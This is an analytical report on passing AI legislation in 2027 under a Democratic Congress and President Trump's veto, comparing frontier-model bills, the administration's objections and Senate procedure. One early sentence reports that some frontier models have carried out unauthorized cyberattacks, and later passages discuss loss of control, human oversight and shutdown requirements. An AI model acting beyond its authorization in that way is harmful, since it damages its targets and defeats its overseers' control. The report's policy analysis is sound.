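# Passing AI legislation in 2027 with a Democratic Congress and President Trump's veto

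## What the November 2026 election changed and what it left in place

In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 20, 2029. Democrats plan many bills on artificial intelligence (AI) and the data centers it runs on, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules on the technology.

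The election gave Democrats their largest majorities in many years, but in both chambers they fall short of the two-thirds of voting members needed to override a veto. To become law, an AI bill in 2027 would therefore need Trump's consent or a good number of Republican votes against him.

### Who won

Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, put the Democrats at 260 of the 435 House seats on December 4. The Republicans have 173 so far. This is the largest House majority any party has won since 1990, when Democrats took 267 seats. The 260th seat was Minnesota's 1st district, where Democrat Jake Johnson led the Republican incumbent, Brad Finstad, by 324 votes before a recount. Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, reports that certification there is due on December 8.

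Two House seats, Louisiana's 5th and 6th districts, are still undecided. Both hold runoffs on December 12 and heavily favor Republicans, according to a New Orleans Times-Picayune report quoted in Political Wire's *Final Two House Races to Be Decided December 12* (2026). If Republicans win both, Democrats will open the new House with a 260 to 175 majority.

The final Senate count is 56 Democrats, including independents who caucus with them, such as Bernie Sanders of Vermont, and 44 Republicans. Democrats took nine seats from Republicans, in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, and the last of those races ended on November 17 (Altimari and Lesniewski, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, 2026). It was the party's largest midterm gain in the Senate since 1958 (Associated Press, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*,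 2026).

The 120th Congress begins in January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is the Democrats' choice for speaker of the House. Senate Democrats elected Chuck Schumer, also of New York, as majority leader on December 1, over a challenge from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and the party's left flank, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. The outgoing Republican Congress sits until January, and any bill it has not enacted by then will lapse, so Democrats who introduced AI bills this autumn will have to reintroduce them.

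### What divided government means here

Government is divided when one party holds the presidency and the other holds at least one chamber of Congress. From January the Democrats will hold both chambers, so besides being able to block bills, they will chair the committees and decide which bills reach a vote. They can also use oversight, Congress's power to investigate through hearings, document requests and subpoenas. The Senate can reject the president's nominees, and either chamber can withhold money he asks for.

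The election "does not automatically reverse executive policy" (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), and Trump still controls the agencies that would have to carry out any new AI law. Senate Republicans can still use the filibuster to block most bills, which need 60 votes to end debate and reach a final vote.

### The law the new Congress inherits

Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI law. The outgoing Republican majority mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report of November 6.

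The Trump administration has handled AI through policy documents and company promises. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted faster permits for infrastructure, fewer regulatory obstacles and exports of American AI. On September 29, 2026, technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains commitments to company-run safeguards, external audits and board oversight. The accord created no statutory regulator but left room for later legislation, as Franzen notes. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", so a federal office with "SI" in its name usually works on AI.

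Binding rules have come from the states, and the most ambitious of them concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Models drop out of this group as better ones arrive, so a statute has to set a threshold for which developers it covers. Today's frontier models solve complex, multistep problems on their own and write their own internal code, and some have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

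California's frontier law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois was the first state to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, one of the Democrats' leading voices on AI policy, lists these laws in an opinion article, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), and adds that California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with the companies. A developer that serves the whole country therefore has different duties in different states, and most states have no frontier law.

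Congress could override this patchwork through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, with or without setting federal rules in their place. Republicans have tried preemption without replacement rules. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main budget package, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House then tried to put the ban into a defense bill. When that failed too, it ordered the Justice Department to act against states that had passed their own AI laws, as Trahan recounts. The state laws survive, and they set a minimum for Democrats, because a federal bill that preempted them and demanded less would leave the country with weaker rules than it has now.

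### What Democrats plan to introduce

The party has several plans, each with different backers. At an event in Washington on November 5, Schumer named protection from higher energy costs as a priority for 2027. When a utility builds plants and power lines for a large new customer such as a data center, it can recover part of the expense through the rates that everyone pays, and Democrats want to shield consumers from that expense. In the House, Greg Landsman of Ohio plans a "mega" bill that would combine proposals on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, the trade publication Broadband Breakfast reported on December 3.

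Trahan leads on independent testing of frontier models. Her staff told Reuters that she would push a bill requiring experts who do not work for the developer to judge leading models against safety standards, and that she would also pursue legislation on liability. Liability has become more pressing with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If an agent does damage that nobody instructed it to do, a court has to decide whether the developer, the user or no one must pay. Trahan wants the law to make clear that companies can be responsible.

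Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI developers. Zoe Lofgren of California, who is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, has spoken more cautiously, telling Reuters that Democrats would work on "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". A new agency seems to be the idea Trump is least likely to accept, since it would need money, staff and legal powers, and he would nominate its head.

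Three proposals have already put parts of this agenda into legislative text for frontier models, but Congress has passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4 in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it run a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws. They differ on who does the testing and how much a developer must prove before release.

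| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent evaluators with embedded access to the largest developers |
| Condition for release | Models must meet government safety standards | The government must approve each advanced model first | No binding federal safety standards |
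| Power to intervene | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | The government can withhold approval | The government can order corrective actions or pause a model |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It goes furthest on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues argue that this would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research.

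They see the draft's timetable as its biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If Trump signed such a bill in July 2027, its main duties would begin in January 2029, the month he leaves office. That is a long delay for a technology that changes this quickly. It could also make the bill easier for this White House to accept, because most of the enforcement would fall to the next administration.

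Trahan introduced the first version of her bill in the summer of 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The revision adds the duty to report near misses as well as critical safety incidents, and the power to pause models. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. His absence is a small, early sign that stronger provisions may reduce Republican support.

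Democrats disagree on how far to regulate AI. In June, before the election, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that favored compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping regulation. Events since the vote have given the second group new arguments. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that top Democrats called for new restrictions after Axios reported on safety alarms inside frontier AI companies. Sanders went further. He planned a Senate speech declaring AI a national emergency and demanding a pause on advanced systems, International Business Times' *Sanders to Declare AI a 'National Emergency' on Senate Floor* (2026) reported on December 2. The party has not yet settled whether to press the president for a pause or a testing requirement, which are very different requests.

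### How far AI decided the election

Trahan sees the result as a mandate from voters. Her best evidence is that voters in 10 states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers and chose to limit development in all but one. She also cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor in their choice for Congress, and concludes that candidates who promised rules on AI won.

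Other accounts treat AI as a minor factor in the election. On election night, the Associated Press' *Democrats Win Control Of Both Chambers Of Congress* (2026) described voters as fed up with high prices and the war in Iran, and the vote as a referendum on Trump's second term. Schumer credited a focus on "costs, corruption, and chaos" in his statement on the 56th Senate seat. Altimari and Lesniewski attributed Democrats' opening in Alaska to anger over food and fuel prices. The morning after the vote, Franzen saw "no single Democratic AI mandate" in Senate gains from Maine to Texas. Transformer, which follows AI politics more closely than most outlets, reserves the label "the AI election" for 2028, in the title of a series that includes Trahan's article.

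The two readings conflict less than they first appear to, because electricity bills are part of the cost of living, and the same voter may be angry about both prices and a nearby data center. The local measures are good evidence that people want limits on construction near them, but much weaker evidence that they want licensing or independent testing of frontier models, which the measures did not address. The exit polls are also limited, since a voter can call AI a major factor and still have chosen a candidate because of the war or the price of groceries. Trahan is also arguing for her own bill.

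On this evidence, Democrats can claim a mandate to protect people from data-center costs, and can point to a vaguer public wish for someone to take charge of AI. Whether that changes any votes in Congress in 2027 depends largely on how Republicans explain their losses. Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran argues in the same Transformer series that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028.

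## What the president and his advisers object to

The Trump administration has made its case against mandatory AI rules in a 2025 policy plan, in speeches and in social media posts, many of them from September 2026. It makes four main arguments. The first is that rules would slow the United States in its race with China, and the second is that fifty different sets of state rules would burden companies. The third is that AI investment brings growth and wealth, and regulation could drive it away. The fourth is that the leading AI companies, or labs, want rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

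In some posts, Trump has rejected any AI rules, but he has also acknowledged a need for some regulation. Most of the administration's objections apply to some bills much more than to others.

### The statements in order

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also told governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules may benefit the company more than the public.

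The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It described AI as a contest for global dominance and recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award federal money. It also recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. So the administration favored some government testing from early on, as long as it was voluntary for companies. At the plan's launch, Trump asked for a single federal standard in place of 50 state ones, and he repeated the request in posts that November and December.

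The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could get out of control with catastrophic results. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google supported a coordinated slowdown the same day, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026).

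On September 13, Trump replied from his golf resort in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. He said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, Duster (2026) took the remarks to mean that he opposed a slowdown but not every guardrail.

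A day later Trump was far less accommodating. He wrote that a "STRONG AND SMART" president was the only guardrail AI needed, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. In another post he asked why industry leaders wanted regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Schwartz (2026), in *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*, reports that Trump compared fears about AI safety to the allegations behind his first-term impeachment. Trump also claimed that the industry was already regulated, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for safety rules.

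Vance sounded different when he spoke to reporters the same day. He said that AI had obvious risks, that the administration was concerned about them, and that "we want to make sure that we regulate smartly". He found it odd that so many frontier companies were begging for regulation and called their appeals "a bit of a Trojan horse". Asked whether Congress or the administration should lead, he said that ideally both would agree on any rules, so that they would last. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) adds that he did not name a company or explain what he thought the companies stood to gain.

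By September 21 Trump was promising that AI would be bigger than the internet and that he would not stifle it, but he now also talked about accountability, according to Bolt's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026). Eight days later he signed the White House accord, which includes internal and external reviews, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported. Trump was now backing outside checks on AI companies, two weeks after he had called himself a sufficient guardrail. The checks were voluntary, and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

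Since the election, Vance has said about a series of technology outages that the government does not foresee a crisis but must "be prepared for everything". Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, also reports that Trump promised before the vote to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. The most specific objection came at the end of November, when Amodei published proposals for a federal law. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported on December 2 that David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, had called the proposals "regulatory capture".

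### The race with China

Trump tends to give the China argument in a single line. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States leads China in AI, but China could still catch up.
2. The country that wins the race will gain a lasting advantage, and winning will help it deal with the dangers of the technology.
3. Mandatory rules would slow American developers enough to put the lead at risk.
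4. China would not accept a similar delay.
5. Therefore Congress should not impose mandatory rules.

The American lead over China in computing power looks very large. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 6, 2026) that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

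This compares two sites, so it does not establish the ratio between the two countries' total capacity. More computing power also does not translate directly into better models. China's best open models, which anyone can download, are only some months behind the strongest American ones. A long regulatory delay would matter with a lead that small, but several weeks of testing would not eliminate the American lead in chips. Chip sales to China could shrink the chip lead more than testing would, and Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

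How long a rule would delay a release depends almost entirely on what the rule requires. A duty to report incidents after they happen would not delay a release. Testing would add little delay if evaluators worked inside the company while it developed the model, as the revised FRONTIER Act would have them do at the largest developers. The MONITOR Act would require prior approval, so a release would have to wait for the government's decision, which could take months if the agency were understaffed.

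The administration has already accepted some delay in principle. Trump's June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Companies also delay their own work. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

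Rules on how a company uses a model internally could delay AI development more than rules on its release. If a finished model must wait 60 days for testing but its developer can use it meanwhile to build the next one, customers get it two months late and research continues. If the developer can't use it for research during those 60 days, the delay can recur with every generation. Over four generations it could reach 240 days, or about eight months, which might be the whole American lead over China. That is an upper limit, because researchers could still use older models. The China argument is therefore stronger against limits on AI-assisted research than against a test before release.

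China also regulates AI, in one respect more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow national rules. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Separate rules require labels on AI-generated content. American federal law has no equivalent. Regulated American companies would therefore not be competing against unregulated Chinese ones.

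The administration still has a good answer. China's rules are largely about political control of what the public sees, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese lab can therefore build a more powerful model without the delay that some American proposals would impose during development. The Chinese example shows that mandatory checks before release are compatible with fast progress, but we can learn much less from it about the effects of limiting internal research.

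The two sides disagree about whether winning the AI race would make the country safe, because they see the danger differently. Staying ahead reduces the risk that a hostile government will have better AI. But if the main risk is that developers will lose control of their own systems, getting there first offers no protection, and hurrying increases the risk. Superville and Tang report that Coxon made this point in television interviews in September, when he said that a race with China "could be equally dangerous". He hoped that Chinese researchers facing the same problems would agree to slow down too. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman have since argued that even an AI with exactly the aims its makers intended might be beyond human control if it became vastly more intelligent than people.

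Trump avoids having to weigh the dangers against delay by calling such fears a hoax. If the dangers are imaginary, rules have no benefit that could justify even a day's delay. An official who accepts that the dangers are real, as Vance did, has to weigh them against the delay, which makes it possible to argue about the terms of a bill.

The best case for the administration goes beyond what Trump has said. AI increasingly helps to build better AI, so a small lead today might grow into a large one, and a short delay might do more harm than it seems to. A law that starts with modest duties may also become stricter under a later president. Supporters of rules can reply that a serious accident could stop American development for much longer than any test would, because the public would demand a halt. Both sides are making forecasts, and neither has much evidence.

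Several Republicans share the goal of beating China in AI but reject the claim that every rule gets in the way. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas treats safety rules and winning as compatible in his Transformer article. He has also worked with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Speaker Johnson said in September that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", but he also warned that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

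The China argument is therefore strong against a national pause or an approval process with no deadline, but weak against incident reporting or testing that runs alongside development.

### Fifty sets of state rules

If one state requires an audit, another a safety plan and a third its own kind of incident report, a company that sells the same model in all three must either pay to comply with each law or build its whole product around the strictest one. Trump has complained that companies cannot be expected to seek 50 approvals. The burden is heaviest for a startup with no legal department.

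This is an exaggerated description of frontier regulation today. Most states have no frontier law, and California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves startups out. States do have many other AI laws, on matters such as deepfakes and automated decisions. The administration's worry about the future is more reasonable, since states could pass frontier laws of their own while Congress does nothing.

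The patchwork argument is also the only one of the four that supports a federal law. Companies' duties would be simpler if one federal standard preempted the state laws. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 is poor evidence of how senators would treat such a standard, since the ban on state laws that they rejected included no federal rules to replace them.

All three frontier proposals now in legislative text would leave stronger state laws in place. This is a problem for Democrats because Trump would see each proposal as adding a federal set of rules on top of the states' rules. A lighter testing requirement would not remove that objection.

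### Growth and the "Golden Goose"

Trump calls data centers the "Golden Goose" and has warned Americans not to kill it. He argues that communities that turn them away will end up "backwards and poor" while the rest of the country gets the jobs and investment. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, contrasts this with a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, in which 61% of Americans and 54% of Republicans opposed a new data center in their community. Schwartz cites a Gallup poll from March in which nearly half of respondents were strongly opposed.

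The polls show that the gains Trump describes have not persuaded many of the people he expects to accept the buildings, including most voters in his own party. This does not refute the economic claim, because a project can enrich the country and still be unwelcome to the people next to it, who live with the noise, the demand for water and perhaps higher electricity bills.

The Golden Goose argument applies mainly to limits on construction. A moratorium on new data centers would stop investment outright. A law that made their owners pay for new power lines would raise the cost of some projects and might move others, but profitable ones would probably go ahead. Trump wrote in January 2026 that technology companies must "pay their own way" for electricity, so he does not regard every such charge as a threat to growth. The argument applies even less to a testing requirement for frontier models,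 which would not stop anyone from building a data center.

Trump's warning about bankruptcy does apply to rules on models, but it is the claim he has supported least. The companies he thinks regulation would ruin are among those asking for it, and his own adviser, Sacks, objects that large labs could easily afford the costs.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public come to serve the companies they regulate. Sacks's version of the charge is about fixed costs, which a company pays whatever its size. If a program of risk assessments and audits costs $10 million a year, it would take a tenth of 1 percent of revenue from a company that brings in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million. The large company might welcome the rule because it loses little and the rule keeps future competitors from getting started.

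Sacks also wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially when they sell a single family of models. Many other businesses adapt small models for their own uses, and assessing every version could cost more than the version is worth. Sacks said Amodei's approach does not work at all for this "long tail of small custom models."

This objection is serious for a law that covers every model but much weaker for one that covers only the largest developers. If the threshold is high enough, only the big labs bear the fixed costs, which gives their small competitors an advantage. The revised FRONTIER Act partly does this by reserving embedded evaluators for the largest developers.

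A threshold that exempts smaller models would address Sacks's complaint about small businesses but leave a safety risk in place. As VandeHei and Allen point out, AI safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. If Congress covers these models too, Sacks's complaint would have merit.

The companies' motives are harder to judge. Vance's "Trojan horse" and Sacks's "regulatory capture" both assume that a company asks for rules because it expects to profit. A company might also ask because it thinks the race is dangerous and that it would lose ground by slowing down alone. Amodei gives this reason when he writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Both motives lead to the same public statements, so we cannot infer the motive from them. The text of a bill is better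 evidence because it shows who would write the safety standards, who would choose and pay the evaluators, and which companies the law would cover.

Sacks gave the labs a different reply in September, when he told their leaders that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. This is hard to reconcile with the China argument, because if slowing down would let China win the race, it would do so whether the companies slowed by agreement or by law. Sacks may only have wanted to expose the chief executives as insincere, but taken at face value, his reply accepts that a slowdown could be tolerable.

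People outside the White House also distrust the labs. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) thinks Trump foolish to reject regulation but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability. A sponsor who advertises the labs' support for a bill may therefore lose votes, and would make Sacks's charge somewhat more credible.

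### All rules, or only some

Officials differ in tone, and possibly in substance. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), a second-hand account from September 15, reports that the administration was quietly split over whether to rein in AI, while Trump kept calling the danger a hoax. The public statements fit that account. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on September 13 that officials would meet to discuss next steps and that he thought the president wanted to hear from members of Congress, but the next morning Trump was writing about a conspiracy.

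Trump objects partly because he sees the safety debate as an attack on him. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, a title taken from Trump's description of himself, Basu (2026) finds that Trump has recast the question in starkly personal terms. Romoser and colleagues describe a related suspicion, which Sacks shares, that Coxon coordinated his resignation with nonprofit groups that Republicans consider hostile to the industry. Coxon says he acted alone. A bill that Trump associates with those groups could meet resistance whatever it contains.

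Trump also faces pressure from part of his own movement to change course. In September, his former chief strategist Steve Bannon joined Bernie Sanders in urging the government to slow the AI race (Oliphant, 2026, *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*). Bannon has no vote in Congress, but his position makes it somewhat easier for Republicans who want safeguards to defend them to Trump's supporters.

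The administration's actions also conflict with a literal reading of the president's posts, which is that he opposes any control over AI. It has sponsored external reviews, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The administration seems to object less to government power over AI than to permanent legal duties that Congress writes and a later administration could enforce. This is an inference from a short record, and Trump has changed his emphasis from one day to the next.

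Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar argument in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. He expects members of the new Congress to want heavy-handed regulation and the administration to want a light touch, and he thinks the threat of a veto could push them toward a modest law that addresses the main concerns. This would require Trump to prefer a modest law to none, and his statements since September give evidence both ways.

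## Getting a bill through the House and the Senate

Trump can sign or veto a bill only after the House and the Senate have passed it in identical words. When the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will control the agenda at every step in both chambers, but they will need Republican votes for most bills on the Senate floor.

Lori Trahan's plan to require independent testing of frontier models illustrates how a bill could move through the House and the Senate. She would start by introducing her revised FRONTIER Act as a new bill.

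| Step | Who controls it in 2027 | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to a committee | The speaker in the House, the presiding officer in the Senate | None |
| Hearings and committee vote | Democratic committee chairs | A majority of the committee |
| House floor | The speaker and the Rules Committee | A majority of those voting |
| Senate floor | The majority leader, though 41 senators can block a bill | 60 to end debate, then a majority |
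| Agreement on one text | Party leaders and committee chairs in both chambers | The same as on each floor |

### Committees

The speaker refers each new House bill to one or more committees, normally on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. Trahan's bill would probably go to Energy and Commerce, on which she sits. The Science Committee could claim jurisdiction over part of the bill because it has traditionally overseen the Commerce Department's work on standards and testing. Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking to chair that committee, would then have some say over the text.

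A committee's chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing, where members question witnesses, and a markup, where they amend the bill and vote on it. Most bills die because no chair schedules them. In the outgoing Congress, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has chaired Energy and Commerce. Roll Call reported that when Trahan and Jay Obernolte published their first draft in June, Republican Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to Guthrie for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. A Democrat will replace Guthrie, and Democrats will have enough seats on the committee to approve a bill without Republican votes.

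In the Senate, a matching bill would probably go to the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington, its senior Democrat, would normally become chair. She released her own AI framework in October, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggests she would be open to a testing bill.

Some senators also want a new committee. John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a select committee on AI in a letter of November 19 (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, then running against Chuck Schumer for majority leader, replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A dedicated committee could build expertise that Congress lacks, but it could also delay a bill, because the Senate would have to create it, staff it and decide which bills it may handle. Hickenlooper meant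 his committee to complement the existing ones, so Trahan's supporters would have little reason to wait for it.

### The House floor

After a committee approves a bill, the Rules Committee sets the length of debate and decides which amendments members may offer. The speaker effectively controls this committee, so Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for speaker, would decide whether and when the House votes on Trahan's bill.

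A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House, or 218 votes if all 435 members vote. The Democrats' 260th seat now looks secure because the Minnesota recount left Jake Johnson 317 votes ahead, according to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026). With 260 members, Democrats could lose 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill without Republican support.

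The House also has a faster procedure, suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires support from two-thirds of those voting. If every member voted, a bill would need 290 votes, including at least 30 Republicans. Jeffries would not need this procedure to pass Trahan's bill, but a successful vote would show that the House had enough votes to override a veto.

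### The Senate floor and the filibuster

As majority leader, Schumer will choose which bills the Senate takes up, but he can't make the Senate vote on them. Senators can keep debate open indefinitely unless 60 of them vote for cloture, the motion to end debate. Opponents once had to hold the floor and keep talking, but *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) explains that a senator can now just object, and the majority must find 60 votes.

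Democrats will have 56 seats, so Schumer will need four Republicans for cloture if every Democrat votes for it. Each Democrat who votes no or misses the vote raises that number by one. Absences matter because cloture takes three-fifths of the whole Senate, not of the senators present. A careful sponsor would therefore want five or six Republicans before asking for a vote.

An AI bill with 60 supporters could still wait months for a vote because it would take up a lot of Senate time and compete with other priorities. Schumer may need cloture once to take up the bill and again to finish it, and opponents can demand up to 30 hours of debate after each successful cloture vote. A contested testing bill could occupy the Senate for a week or more. Mesa reports that Schumer's plan for his first 100 days features health care and tariffs, and the Senate must also confirm nominees and fund the government.

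Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills with 51 votes, avoiding the filibuster. A tax on data centers might qualify, but a requirement that AI companies let outside experts test their models almost certainly would not, because its main purpose is regulation. A reconciliation bill still needs the president's signature.

### Agreement on one text

The two chambers rarely pass identical text the first time. One chamber can accept the other's version, they can exchange amendments, or they can appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. Both must then approve the final text, and Republican senators can filibuster it again.

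This gives the Senate more influence over the final bill. Suppose the House passed Trahan's bill with the power to pause a model, but the four Republican senators Schumer needed insisted on removing that power. If the House rejected the weaker version, it would probably get no law. Negotiators can avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on the main terms before either chamber votes.

### Whether Democrats will change the filibuster

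The Senate can change its practice by a simple majority vote to set a new precedent, known as the "nuclear option". Democrats used it in 2013 to let a simple majority end debate on most nominees, and Republicans extended that to Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Schumer tried to weaken the filibuster for voting rights bills in 2022 but failed because two Democrats who have since left the Senate, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, voted with Republicans.

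Schumer hasn't said what he will do this time. On December 1, the day Democrats reelected him leader, he told reporters that the caucus would discuss the filibuster "at great length" and that the talks would begin soon (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*). Van Hollen had called the rule "anti-democratic", but even he wanted Democrats to seek four Republican votes first, and then discuss how much obstruction would justify a change.

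Democrats would struggle to find the votes to abolish the filibuster. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), an analysis by the reform group Expand Democracy, points out that Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans, so Democrats need 51 votes and can lose only five senators. Four members of the caucus have already publicly opposed abolition: John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, Jacky Rosen of Nevada, Mark Warner of Virginia and Angus King of Maine. Two more refusals would defeat it. Andy Kim of New Jersey has called a change to the filibuster a "double-edged sword" and wants to try other options first.

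A narrower reform may be more realistic. Democrats could require opponents to speak continuously or exempt certain kinds of bills from the 60-vote threshold. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Montana Republican, have proposed rules that would let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority and keep the 60-vote threshold for other bills. That could help a testing bill with Republican sponsors, depending on how many Republican sponsors the rules required. But the package needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want the Senate to adopt it before Daines leaves in January.

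None of these changes would remove the veto. Without the filibuster, 51 Democrats could send Trahan's bill to Trump, but overriding his veto would take 67 senators if all 100 voted. If Trump actively supported a bill, Schumer could probably find four Republicans to support it under the current rules. The filibuster matters most for a bill that Trump would tolerate but Republican senators dislike.

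Some Democrats also want to reform the filibuster so that they can make Trump veto popular bills in public. Tomasky (2026), in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, argues that a Democratic Senate and a Republican president make this the right time. A simple majority could then send Trump bills that Republican senators can now block with a filibuster. But that would help Democrats campaign in 2028 more than it would help them enact an AI law in 2027, and a future Republican majority could also pass bills with a simple majority.

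### How the majority could fail on its own

Counting 56 votes for an AI bill assumes that every Democrat supports it. In *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026), Gregory Wawro, a political scientist at Columbia University, cautions against expecting them all to vote "in lockstep". AI has already divided the party at least twice, over preemption and over data centers.

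The fight over preemption began in June. The draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Democrats' commission on AI refused to support the draft the day it came out. The commission's leaders, Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption.
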